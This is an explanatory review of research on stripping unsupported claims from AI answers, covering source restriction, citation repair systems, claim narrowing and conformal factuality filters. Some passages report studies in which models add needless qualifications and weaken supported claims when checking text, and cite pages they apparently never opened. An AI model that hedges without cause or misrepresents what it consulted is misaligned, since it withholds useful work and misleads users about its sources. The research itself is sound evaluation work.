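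In another test, without either instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time when it saw the document with the question, but only 85.1% of the time when it had answered from memory before seeing the document. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. All five models kept their remembered answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. A user who wants an answer from particular documents should therefore include them with the first question.

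These results are consistent with those of Tao and colleagues if most leakage consists of additions. A short question about a film's director has one answer, and the document supplies it. An open question leaves room for details that the document doesn't mention, and the model adds some from memory. A strict instruction reduces such additions, but it also makes the model repeat any errors in the documents.

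### Coverage, refusals and thinner answers

The main experiment by Einarsson and colleagues shows how much can be lost by limiting a system to a closed set of sources. Evrópuvefur had about 670 articles on the EU, written by experts and approved by editors. The researchers had the service answer each of 287 questions twice, once from these articles and once by searching the open web. The service had no real users yet, so software generated the questions from material on the referendum debate.

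Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They judged the quality of each answer and separately flagged any source they considered unfit.

| | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Had relevant sources* | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits* | 87% | 72% |

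\* Among evaluations that judged the question answered.

The web search answered nearly twice as many questions, but when the approved articles covered a question, the answers were more often publishable. The two rates of flagged sources aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag an approved article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets and opinion pieces, which the system had been told to avoid.

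The flags are individual reviewers' opinions. A second reviewer saw fewer than one in five of the answers, and two reviewers both flagged a source in only six. Reviewers could also see whether a source was an approved article or a web page, which may have influenced what they flagged.

The coverage gap is unusually large because nobody had updated the articles since 2013, so they were of little use for answering questions about a debate in 2026. A current collection would cover more, but someone would have to maintain it, and it still wouldn't cover new questions until someone had written about them.

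Of the answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the service's material was insufficient. The same statement appeared in 70% of all answers from the approved articles, which implies that roughly a quarter of them acknowledged a gap but still addressed the question. Einarsson and colleagues regard an honest refusal as close to what a public service should give. Refusals still counted as failures on the reviewers' form, and many users would also consider them failures.

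Instead of relying on a system that refuses to answer, a user could avoid bad sources by running the web search and rejecting every answer with a flagged source. By the study's figures, about 60 in 100 answers would address the question and have no flagged source, compared with at most 49 in 100 from the approved articles. The user would get more answers, but somebody would have to check the sources of every one. Using only approved articles makes that check largely unnecessary.

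A system could also combine the two approaches. Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding the service's own articles to the list of sites that the web search should prefer. This would probably have only a modest effect, because in their April test the model mostly cited sites that weren't on the list. A program that always searched the approved articles first, and turned to the web only when they didn't answer the question, would not depend on the model's choice of sources. But it would often need the web. Of 179 questions that reviewers judged in both versions, the web search answered 82 that the articles did not, and the articles answered 8 that the web search did not.

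Restricting sources can also make an answer less complete even when the system doesn't refuse to answer. In the ALCE test, ChatGPT covered less when it wrote from retrieved passages. If a search limited to official sites misses Marrowick's new signs, the reader may not notice, because nothing in the answer indicates the omission. A system that writes a full draft and then deletes from it can at least show the user what it removed.

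## Checking a finished answer and deleting what fails

When a system checks a finished draft instead of restricting what the model reads, the model can write from any source or from memory, and a later step determines what stays. The table applies the four options for a claim that fails the check to the Marrowick answer.

| Option | Example | What it preserves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a better source | Look for council minutes that record the seven-to-four vote (C) | The whole claim | The new source may not support the claim either |
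| Narrow the wording | Cut "because drivers slowed down" (B) | The supported part | Needless hedges, or a changed meaning |
| Flag the claim | Mark the vote "no source found" (C) | The whole claim, with a warning | The reader may ignore the flag |
| Delete the claim | Remove the survey that never took place (D) | Nothing of the claim | True claims disappear, and the remaining text may suffer |

### Replacing the citation or the wording

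It makes sense to look for a better source before deleting a claim, because many failed claims have support in a document the system has already retrieved. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) audited answers from a RAG product at Amazon. When their baseline model cited a document that didn't support a fact, the fact appeared in another retrieved document about 80% of the time. For three other models, the figure was between 67% and 91%.

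CiteFix splits an answer at its citation markers and compares each piece with every retrieved document. It then replaces the piece's citations with the same number of best-matching documents. One version mostly counts shared words and takes about 0.015 seconds per piece. It increased the baseline model's share of correctly cited facts by 13.6%, but slightly worsened the citations of a model that was better at citing. The test used only 50 questions, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

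CiteFix always picks the closest match, even when no document supports the claim. The new citation therefore needs its own check, especially because readers may trust it without checking it themselves. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted answers more when they had citations, even ones chosen at random from earlier questions.

When only a detail lacks support, a claim can be narrowed to what the evidence confirms. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that an agreement was signed in Geneva in a particular year, where the evidence confirms only the place. Their system writes a less specific version of each claim, scores both versions against the evidence, and keeps the most specific one that scores high enough. If neither does, it deletes the claim. They compared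 this system with simpler treatments on 11,705 claims written by GPT-5.4.

| Treatment | Claims left | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,705 | 92.3% |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% |
| Delete claims | 10,823 | 98.8% |
| Narrow or delete claims | 11,085 | 98.7% |

Judging by the published scores, the narrowing system kept about as many claims in full as deletion did, and kept roughly 260 more in a less specific form. The gain is small partly because most of the claims were already supported.

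In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) also found that narrowing claims works better than removing them. Narrowing improved their measure of the trade-off between errors and lost information by up to 36%. One of their examples is the 2023 claim by Google's chatbot Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without the words "very first". Their system narrows claims when the model's self-reported confidence is low, so the result doesn't show that the remaining claims match a cited source.

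A model that rewrites claims may also add unnecessary qualifications. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from computer science papers. The models added almost no new qualifications when asked only to polish the text, but many when asked to check the claims. Two PhD students compared 60 of the added qualifications with the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong, and disagreed about the rest.

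GPT-6-astra also retracted some claims outright. The students agreed on 18 of these retractions, and none involved a claim that both considered supported. Some of its other changes weakened supported claims. The students agreed on four of these changes and judged all four unnecessary. Four readers found its most cautious rewrites harder to read than its polished versions. The models had seen only one paragraph of each paper, so a system given the cited source might hedge less.

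### Flags and combined systems

A flag leaves the decision to the reader, so it helps only if the reader acts on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Participants reported trusting the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but several did little editing in the time they had. Wikipedia's policy is that editors who tag or remove a statement should explain their concern. A flag in an AI answer could likewise distinguish "the source gives a different figure" from "the source is behind a paywall", since only the first suggests the claim is wrong.

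*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes fact-checking articles from supplied documents. An editing model can rewrite an unsupported sentence, give it a better citation, or remove it if the evidence supports no version of it. If the edits make the article too short or too long, or remove all its citations, the program returns to the unedited draft.

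To save computation, the editing model runs only if the draft has fewer than three citations, fewer than two distinct sources, or a substantial factual sentence with no citation. A draft with none of these problems skips this step even if the cited pages don't support it. A later step adds missing citations and removes invalid or redundant ones, but it has no rule for deleting an unsupported sentence.

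### RARR

An influential early system of this kind is RARR, which Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built mainly on Google's PaLM language model. It works on text from any model, in five steps:

1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking.
2. The system puts each question to Google Search, retrieves five pages, and keeps the most relevant excerpt of up to four sentences.
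3. PaLM compares the answer implied by the passage with the answer implied by the excerpt.
4. If the two disagree, PaLM changes the passage to match the excerpt, altering as little as possible. The system rejects very large edits.
5. It selects up to five excerpts as an "attribution report" for the finished text.

In one example, a passage dated an Indian pay commission's report to 2016. RARR found a page that gave the date as November 2015 and changed the year in the passage.

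The system searches with questions because searching for a claim tends to find pages that repeat it. When it used the statement that California produces the most peaches as a query, it found an article that made the same claim. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article, which said South Carolina had overtaken California.

Gao, Dai and colleagues use two measures. Attribution is the share of sentences that the attribution report fully supports, as judged by people. Preservation measures how much of the original survives:

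preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance / length of original, 0)

Intent is 1 if people judge that the revision fully preserves the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The pay commission passage has 131 characters and RARR changed one, so its preservation is 1 − 1/131, or about 0.99. If an editor only deletes text and keeps the intent, preservation equals the share of characters left.

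The researchers compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing model, and with the revision step of the chatbot LaMDA. The table gives the results for PaLM's answers to factual questions.

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent fully preserved | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1% |

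EFEC achieved the highest attribution, but often by cutting a passage down to one sentence. It reduced a passage about a pay commission to the statement that the commission was created in 2014. RARR kept far more of the original text, but more than half of the sentences still lacked full support because RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. Removing unsourced text would require a further step that deletes those claims.

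Editing can also introduce errors. One passage correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on the American network NBC. RARR found a page advertising repeats on another channel, MeTV, and replaced NBC with MeTV, which made the passage false even though it now agreed with a source.

RARR's design allows users to limit its search to a collection they trust, so they can apply their own standard for sources after the model has written freely. Excluding a major source need not hurt the results much. When the researchers removed Wikipedia from the search, an automatic score combining attribution and preservation fell from 68.1 to 64.3 on the factual questions. Limiting the search to a small collection of approved documents would probably lower the score more.

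### AtomCite

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, present a system that can delete claims as well as repair citations. It handles answers about a long document, such as a contract, in which each claim cites a page. It has five stages:

1. **Parse.** Software splits the answer into pairs of a claim and its cited page.
2. **Collect evidence.** It loads the cited page, both as an image and as machine-read text, and up to two pages on either side.
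3. **Check.** One model call compares the claim with the page's text and another compares it with the image. If the claim fails, the system searches the neighbouring pages for support.
4. **Combine.** If one check confirms the claim and the other finds it false, the system records a conflict. In milder disagreements the image decides, because machine-read text often omits stamps, handwriting and the structure of tables.
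5. **Act.** Fixed rules turn the verdict into an action.

| Verdict | Action |
|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim | Keep it |
| Only a neighbouring page supports it | Keep the claim and change the page number |
| None of these pages supports it | Remove the claim |
| The checks conflict or reach no verdict | Keep the claim and flag it |

A citation counts as correct only if the page it cites supports the claim. Neighbouring pages can help correct a citation, but support found there doesn't make the original page number right. The software enforces this rule instead of relying on a prompt.

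The rule that makes the image decisive prevents many wrongful deletions. When the researchers replaced it with a stricter rule for combining the two checks, the share of correctly cited claims that the Gemini version recognized fell from 90.4% to 65.0%.

Qian and colleagues tested the system on 928 citations. Of these, 318 were correct, 362 pointed to the wrong page, and 248 were attached to claims that were invented, altered or only partly supported. Citation precision therefore started at 34.3%. The last column shows the share of errors on which the system took some action.

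| System | Precision after correction | Retention | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite with Gemini | 89.9% | 91.8% | 95.4% |
| AtomCite with Claude | 87.7% | 91.8% | 94.1% |
| AtomCite with GPT | 87.0% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| CiteFix | 50.3% | 100% | 54.9% |
| RARR | 36.8% | 94.0% | 15.7% |

The two older systems were at a disadvantage. CiteFix can only replace citations, so it can't remove an invented claim, and its perfect retention means little. The researchers rebuilt it from its description and left out the version that needs private training data. They also ran RARR without its web search, giving it only the text of the cited page, and RARR can't change a page number. The comparison shows that a system for this task needs both repair and removal, but it isn't a fair test of RARR as designed.

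AtomCite also deletes some true claims that its retention figure doesn't seem to include. For 111 of the 362 wrong page numbers, the nearest correct page was more than two pages away. The system can't find those pages, so its rules call for deleting the claims even though the document supports them. Searching more pages would reach some of them, but the researchers found that a wider search made the repairs less precise.

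The team then collected errors that models had made by themselves, and a different checker looked best on these. Software had labelled 2,468 citations as errors because the cited page wasn't on a list of pages known to contain the answer. By these labels, a version of AtomCite that used only the machine-read text caught about 90% of the errors, and the full version caught 79% to 82%.

Two people then reviewed the 914 cases in which at least one checker had disagreed with the label. They found that 450 of the supposed errors were correct citations, often mislabeled because the list of pages was incomplete. The text-only version had rejected many of these, and under the faulty labels those rejections counted as successes. With the corrected labels, the full version was right about 97% of the time and the text-only version about 91%. The text-only version still caught slightly more of the real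 errors, but it rejected almost half of the good citations. Choosing a checker by the original labels would therefore have led to deleting far more supported text.

On these natural errors, AtomCite kept 88.0% to 94.7% of the supported claims, but only 51% to 59% of its new page numbers were on the list of known correct pages. The true share is probably higher because the list is incomplete. Qian and colleagues warn that the system could reassign an invented claim to a page that only looks plausible, and they recommend that a person review removals when the stakes are high.

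The results apply to page citations within a document that the user supplies, and the test documents were English business and legal papers. AtomCite doesn't search the web or judge whether the document is a good source.

### What a deletion step keeps and loses

How much of the answer is kept after deletion matters as much as the share of remaining claims that are supported, as Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works.

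Suppose that an answer contains 100 claims, 70 of them supported. A checker keeps 90% of the supported claims and removes 90% of the others. That leaves 63 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, so 63 of the remaining 66 claims (95.5%) are supported, and the answer has lost 7 good claims. In general,

share supported afterwards = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − d)),

where p is the share supported at the start, r is the retention and d is the share of unsupported claims removed. The table uses the same checker on answers of different quality.

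| Supported at the start | Claims left | Supported afterwards | Good claims deleted | Bad claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 34 | 79.4% | 3 | 63 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 90.0% | 5 | 45 |
| 70 of 100 | 66 | 95.5% | 7 | 27 |
| 90 of 100 | 82 | 98.8% | 9 | 9 |

For the worst answer, about one deletion in 22 is a mistake, but a fifth of the remaining claims are still unsupported. For the best answer, half of the deletions are mistakes. If more than 90 of the 100 claims had support at the start, this checker would delete more supported claims than unsupported ones. In practice, its error rates would also vary because some answers contain claims that are harder to check.

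AtomCite's precision of 87% to 90% also depends on the starting share of wrong citations, which was about two-thirds in its test. With the same error rates, precision would be higher on an answer with a smaller share of wrong citations, but more of the deletions would be mistakes, as a proportion of the total deleted.

Repairing citations before deleting claims can save more claims than a better checker would. Suppose 24 of the 30 unsupported claims in the 70-claim example merely have the wrong citation, about the same proportion as in CiteFix's baseline model. Deleting claims without this repair would discard about 22 of those 24, about three times as many as the 7 good claims lost through the checker's mistakes.

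### Damage to the remaining text

These figures treat each claim as independent, but sentences in an answer often depend on one another, and one may limit what another claims. Suppose the Marrowick answer reports an 18% fall in injuries, with a citation, and then says, without a citation, that the police changed how they record minor injuries that year. If a filter deletes the second sentence, the first looks like stronger evidence than it is. A system can avoid this by treating a claim and its qualifications as a unit.

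Deletion can also remove a person or fact that later sentences need, as in the George Harrison example. *Relevant but Incomplete* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in programs that shorten documents before a model reads them. In one example, a program kept a sentence about Tim DuBois and another placing Southwest City in McDonald County, but deleted the statement that DuBois was born in Southwest City. The remaining text no longer showed which county he was born in.

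Hu and colleagues had one such program cut 80 long documents to 30% of their length. On average, 30.5% of the remaining sentences mentioned something that a deleted sentence had introduced, and every document had at least one such sentence. Lighter cuts did less damage in a separate test on questions that require two linked passages. The program kept the passage with the answer but lost the one needed to interpret it in 31.1% of cases when it kept 30% of the text, and in 6.3% when it kept 70%. These programs select text by relevance, so a filter that selects by support may have different rates.

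Rewriting a sentence can also leave a conclusion that no longer follows from it. RARR corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

Deletion can make an answer one-sided if the evidence for one side is harder to cite. For example, if Marrowick's transport department described the benefits of the new speed limit in an official report, but the only record of shopkeepers' complaints was a resident's blog, a filter that admits only official sources would keep the benefits and delete the complaints. Every remaining sentence would be properly sourced, so the citation scores would not reveal the problem. A user could notice it only by looking at what the filter had removed.

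A strict filter may also delete common knowledge for lack of a source, because people rarely write down what everybody knows. For the claim "Video games require electricity", Gao, Dai and colleagues found that web searches tend to return pages on related but different topics. A system could exempt such claims, but the researchers note that judging whether a claim needs a source can be subjective.

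Some of this damage can be repaired. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to find deleted sentences that the remaining text depends on, and put the most important ones back. The text grew only from 30% to 31% of its original length, and another model's accuracy on questions about it rose by 4.7 percentage points. In an answer stripped of unsourced claims, however, the missing sentence may be one that failed the check. The system would then have to restore it with a flag or repair the later sentence, for example by replacing "He was 25 years old" with "George Harrison was 25 years old".

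## Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

Even with a good checker, a user can't know how many unsupported claims will remain in the next answer, because that depends on how many it had to begin with. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a filter with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a probability, such as 90%, and the system sets the filter so that, with at least that probability, an answer has no unsupported claims left. Mohri and Hashimoto call the method conformal factuality, after conformal prediction, the statistical technique it uses.

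### Setting the cut-off

The system splits an answer into claims and gives each one a score, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be good. Any program can supply the scores, for example an entailment model or a language model that rates its own confidence. The user then picks α, the largest acceptable chance that a bad claim survives, and the system finds the cut-off in four steps:

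1. People or a program label every claim in n calibration answers as good or bad.
2. For each of these answers, software notes the score of the highest-scoring bad claim. An answer with no bad claims gets minus infinity.
3. Software sorts the n noted scores from lowest to highest and takes the k-th as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In every new answer, the system keeps only the claims that score above the cut-off.

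Suppose nine calibration answers give the scores 0.21, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.90. Suppose also that the five sentences about Marrowick score 0.94 (A), 0.66 (B), 0.40 (C), 0.15 (D) and 0.83 (E).

| α | (n + 1)(1 − α) | k | Cut-off | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 0.71 | A and E |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | A |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 10 | Infinity | None |

In the last row, k is 10 but there are only nine scores, so no finite cut-off provides the guarantee and the system has to delete everything. With n labelled answers, the smallest α that works is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 here. An α of 0.05 requires at least 19 labelled answers, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

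At an α of 0.1, a single calibration answer, in which a bad claim scored 0.90, determines the cut-off. This cut-off removes Sentence E even though its source fully supports it.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let V be the score of the highest-scoring bad claim in the new answer. A bad claim survives only if V is above the cut-off.

Now sort V together with the n calibration scores. If the new question and answer come from the same process as the calibration ones, V is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. (Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks any ties.) V is above the k-th smallest calibration score only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k positions, so

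P(a bad claim survives) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = 1 − k / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The last step follows because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). With nine calibration answers and an α of 0.2, a bad claim can remain only if V ranks in the top two of ten positions, which has a probability of 0.2. When k is n + 1, the system keeps no claims, so no bad claim can remain.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate. With random scores, the filter would still meet it but would have to delete far more good claims.

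### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to whole answers. A 90% target means that about nine in ten filtered answers contain no bad claims, which is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be good. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no claims.

The probability is an average over questions like those in the calibration set, so the filter may fail much more often on one subject than on another. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time, and the success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random choices of those answers. A company that calibrates once on a small set and keeps that cut-off could therefore be well below its target without knowing it.

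The definition of a "bad" claim comes from the labels that people or a program gave the calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims by hand with Google, counting false and unverifiable claims as bad and subjective ones as good. They note that the guarantee holds for any definition, including the verdicts of an automatic fact-checker. In that case, the guarantee is only that the checker would find nothing wrong.

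For a user who wants unsourced text removed, a bad claim is most naturally defined as one that no admissible source supports. The proof would work unchanged with this definition. Two later studies used definitions close to this one. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label claims by whether a supplied reference text supports them well. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) used a model to label them based on retrieved Wikipedia text and a reference answer. Neither study tested whether the text met a user's standard of authority.

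A developer could add that requirement by giving the system only admissible documents, or by assigning the lowest possible score to any claim whose source isn't on the user's list. Someone would still have to label a set of answers by the user's standard, and relabel them if the standard changed.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts for each of three tasks. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers agreed with the claim. The table gives approximate results.

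| Task | Answers with no bad claims, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google users | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

Biographies lost the most because GPT-4 invented many details about little-known people. When asked about Luis Guillermo Rivera, it described a Colombian high jumper with a birth date and a personal best. The filter deleted every claim, and the final answer recommended using a search engine. In another case, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes, but the filtered answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so a reader would not learn that the name was ambiguous.

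After filtering, GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into readable prose. The guarantee extends to this prose only if GPT-4 adds and drops nothing, which it is prompted to do but may not. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest also showing users the list of remaining claims so they can compare it with the prose.

### Cut-offs that depend on the question

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, show that a filter can meet its guarantee on average but fail more often for some groups. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by page views. With a single cut-off for everyone, the filter failed to meet its guaranteed standard more often for obscure people than for famous ones.

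Their remedy is to make the cut-off depend on features of the question, fitted so that the promise holds within each group that the developer has chosen in advance:

P(no bad claim survives | the question belongs to group G) = 1 − α, for every group G.

The new filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones, and its error rate was about the same in every group. But the claim scores were so weak in this experiment that Cherian and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it had no more than three false claims left.

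They also tested a filter that adjusts α to the question to keep at least 70% of the claims. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee preserved nearly all of it. In tests on medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were reliable. But a 63% guarantee allows more than a third of such answers to contain an unsubstantiated claim, which is unlikely to satisfy a user who asked for all such claims to be removed.

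Better scores avoid this compromise. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores on the medical questions, and the filter kept 39% of claims at a fixed 90% target, compared with 24% for Mohri and Hashimoto's agreement score.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the question how strict the filter needs to be. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by that prediction, then calibrates one cut-off for the rescaled scores. In a test on answers about inventions and landmarks, an ordinary cut-off met its target on average but was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. Rescaling brought both subjects close to the target, although the formal guarantee still covers only the average.

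This method requires many labelled answers, because the researchers need separate sets for training, calibration and testing. They produced 300 answers for each of eight subjects. Computing the scores also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object to adjustable error rates in fields such as medicine and law, where users need a fixed guarantee. They also think earlier methods delete too much because calibration uses only the worst claim in each answer, so one badly scored claim can raise the cut-off for all answers. Their method multiplies together the claims' estimated probabilities of being true, starting with the highest, and keeps claims until the product falls below a cut-off.

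For example, estimates of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 give running products of 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a cut-off of 0.80 keeps three claims. If the estimates were exact and errors were independent, the product would be the probability that all the claims kept so far are true. But the estimates are rough, so the method combines estimates from several language models and uses labelled answers to set a separate cut-off for each group of questions. Noh and colleagues report that the method kept substantially more claims than the earlier methods while meeting the target.

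### Keeping chains of reasoning intact

All these filters assess claims one at a time, so they can delete a step that a later step depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a maths solution that computes the slope of a line in two ways. The ordinary filter deleted the second calculation but kept the next line, which begins "Setting these equal".

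In this method, every surviving claim must follow from the claims before it, the question or accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o first draws a graph showing which claims depend on which. At each possible cut-off, software removes the claims that score too poorly and everything that depends on them. The calibration step then looks for the cut-off at which the remaining claims are correct and form a complete argument.

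On maths problems, the method reached 90% by this stricter standard while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The researchers also tried running the ordinary filter first, then deleting any steps that depended on removed ones. That also produced coherent answers, but it often overshot the target, deleting more than the user had asked for.

Second attempts were also more accurate when they started from coherent remnants. GPT's answers to the original problems had an error rate of 28%. When GPT filled in the gaps in remnants from a filter with a 95% target, the error rate fell to 10% with the coherent filter but only to 26% with the ordinary one.

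The method doesn't extend easily to factual answers. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and some contained cycles, because facts about a person's life don't follow from one another as steps in a proof do.

### When the answers change

The proof assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues tested what happens in RAG when the new answers differ. Their tasks were writing biographies, solving maths problems and answering questions from Google users. To make retrieval as easy as possible, they gave the model the right reference text for each question, such as the subject's Wikipedia page for a biography. A language model, gpt-5-nano, labelled the claims. On a sample of 200, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time.

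The researchers first tested what happens when the model that writes the answers changes. They filtered answers from small open models, using a cut-off calibrated on either 50 answers from the same model or 50 older answers from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 cut-off, the share of filtered answers free of bad claims often fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in maths. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the target for one open model, but it kept few true claims, and it missed the target for another model. A developer who replaces the model behind a chatbot would therefore need to label new answers and calibrate again.

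This test did not change the subject of the questions. The results for inventions and landmarks suggest that a filter calibrated on both subjects would miss its target if users started asking only about landmarks.

In the second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the new answers with distractors, which are plausible false claims. They had gpt-5-nano write each distractor and kept it only if the model judged that it could have made the claim itself. The success rate fell sharply as the share of distractors rose. Setting a very high target recovered some of the loss but also deleted many true claims. The test is deliberately harsh, since ordinary answers don't contain errors selected for being convincing.

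The researchers then tried to prepare the filter by adding distractors to the calibration answers too. When 25% of the true claims in the new answers had been replaced, the results depended on the share replaced in the calibration answers:

| Replaced in calibration | Success rate | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Still far below the target | The user gets a false assurance |
| 25% | About on target | Many more empty answers |
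| 50% | On target or above | Even stricter filtering |

Calibrating on answers with the same share of distractors as users will encounter restores the guarantee, because the calibration answers then resemble the ones being filtered. It doesn't make the scores better at separating distractors from true claims, so the filter can remove the distractors only by raising the cut-off until it removes many true claims too. Developers also can't know in advance how many distractors their users will encounter.

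Larger models did not reliably give better scores. On biographies, a small entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference text did at least as well as language models rating their confidence. It needed between a thirtieth and a hundredth of their computation, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. On maths problems, the language models' ratings preserved more true claims.

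### Empty answers

A filter can meet its target mostly by returning empty answers. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims were enough to answer the question. They found that filtered answers had low usefulness when the target was high, even though the reference text contained the information needed.

Rehman and Yeh report results for systems that search several times before answering. With a 95% target, 97.2% of GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers to HotpotQA questions counted as fully supported, but 89.2% of all its answers were empty. Of the non-empty answers, only 78.5% were fully supported. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, raising the target from 80% to 95% reduced the share of non-empty answers from 64.6% to 9.7%, while the share of those that were fully supported rose only from 70.3% to 71.7%.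 Users therefore can't assume that a non-empty answer from a "95%" filter has a 95% chance of being fully supported.

Rehman and Yeh repeated the test in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which determined when to search again and did better.

| Questions | Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
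| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| | 90% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 88.8% |
| | 95% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| | 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| | 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| | 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| | 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

Without a filter, about 65 of every 100 answers to Natural Questions were fully supported and 35 were not. With the 95% target, about 17 answers were left, 15 of them fully supported. The filter kept about 33 faulty answers from the user, but it also emptied at least 50 that were fully supported.

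Some of this loss comes from the small calibration set. Each cut-off was based on only 30 calibration answers, so at the 95% target k was 30 and the worst answer set the cut-off, as in the example with nine scores. This raised the effective target to 30/31, or 96.8%. A larger calibration set would allow a slightly lower cut-off. The percentages are rough because GPT-6 Luna labelled its own claims and each test used only 60 questions.

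The scoring method probably matters more. For each retrieved passage, Rehman and Yeh multiply its similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, then use the highest product as the claim's score. This measures whether a passage is on the same topic as the claim. It may barely distinguish a correct date from a wrong one, because both versions resemble the passage equally well. A score that directly tests whether a passage supports the claim could keep more true claims, but Chen and colleagues found that every scoring method they compared on biographies, including entailment models, kept few true claims at high targets.

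## Asking the chatbot itself to make the cuts

Most users have only a chat window, without a separate checker or a calibrated filter. They can type "Remove anything without an authoritative source." The reply may be shorter and have a link after every sentence, but the user can't tell from it how the model selected what to cut.

### What the request involves

To do this properly, the model has to complete four steps:

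1. Find the claims in its earlier answer and work out which citation covers each one.
2. Open the cited sources again, or recall what they contain.
3. Decide whether each source supports its claim and counts as authoritative.
4. Write a version without the failed claims that leaves everything else intact.

Some products have editing tools that change only part of a text. In an ordinary chat, though, the model generates the whole answer again with the old version in its context, so it can also change sentences the user wanted to keep.

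The second step matters most because the conversation contains the old answer and its links but may no longer contain the text of the cited pages. The model may never have opened those pages at all. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. A model that doesn't reopen its sources can judge only how plausible a claim seems and how respectable the source's name sounds. In the Marrowick answer, it might keep sentence D because "Marrowick Residents' Survey 2024" sounds official, although no such survey exists.

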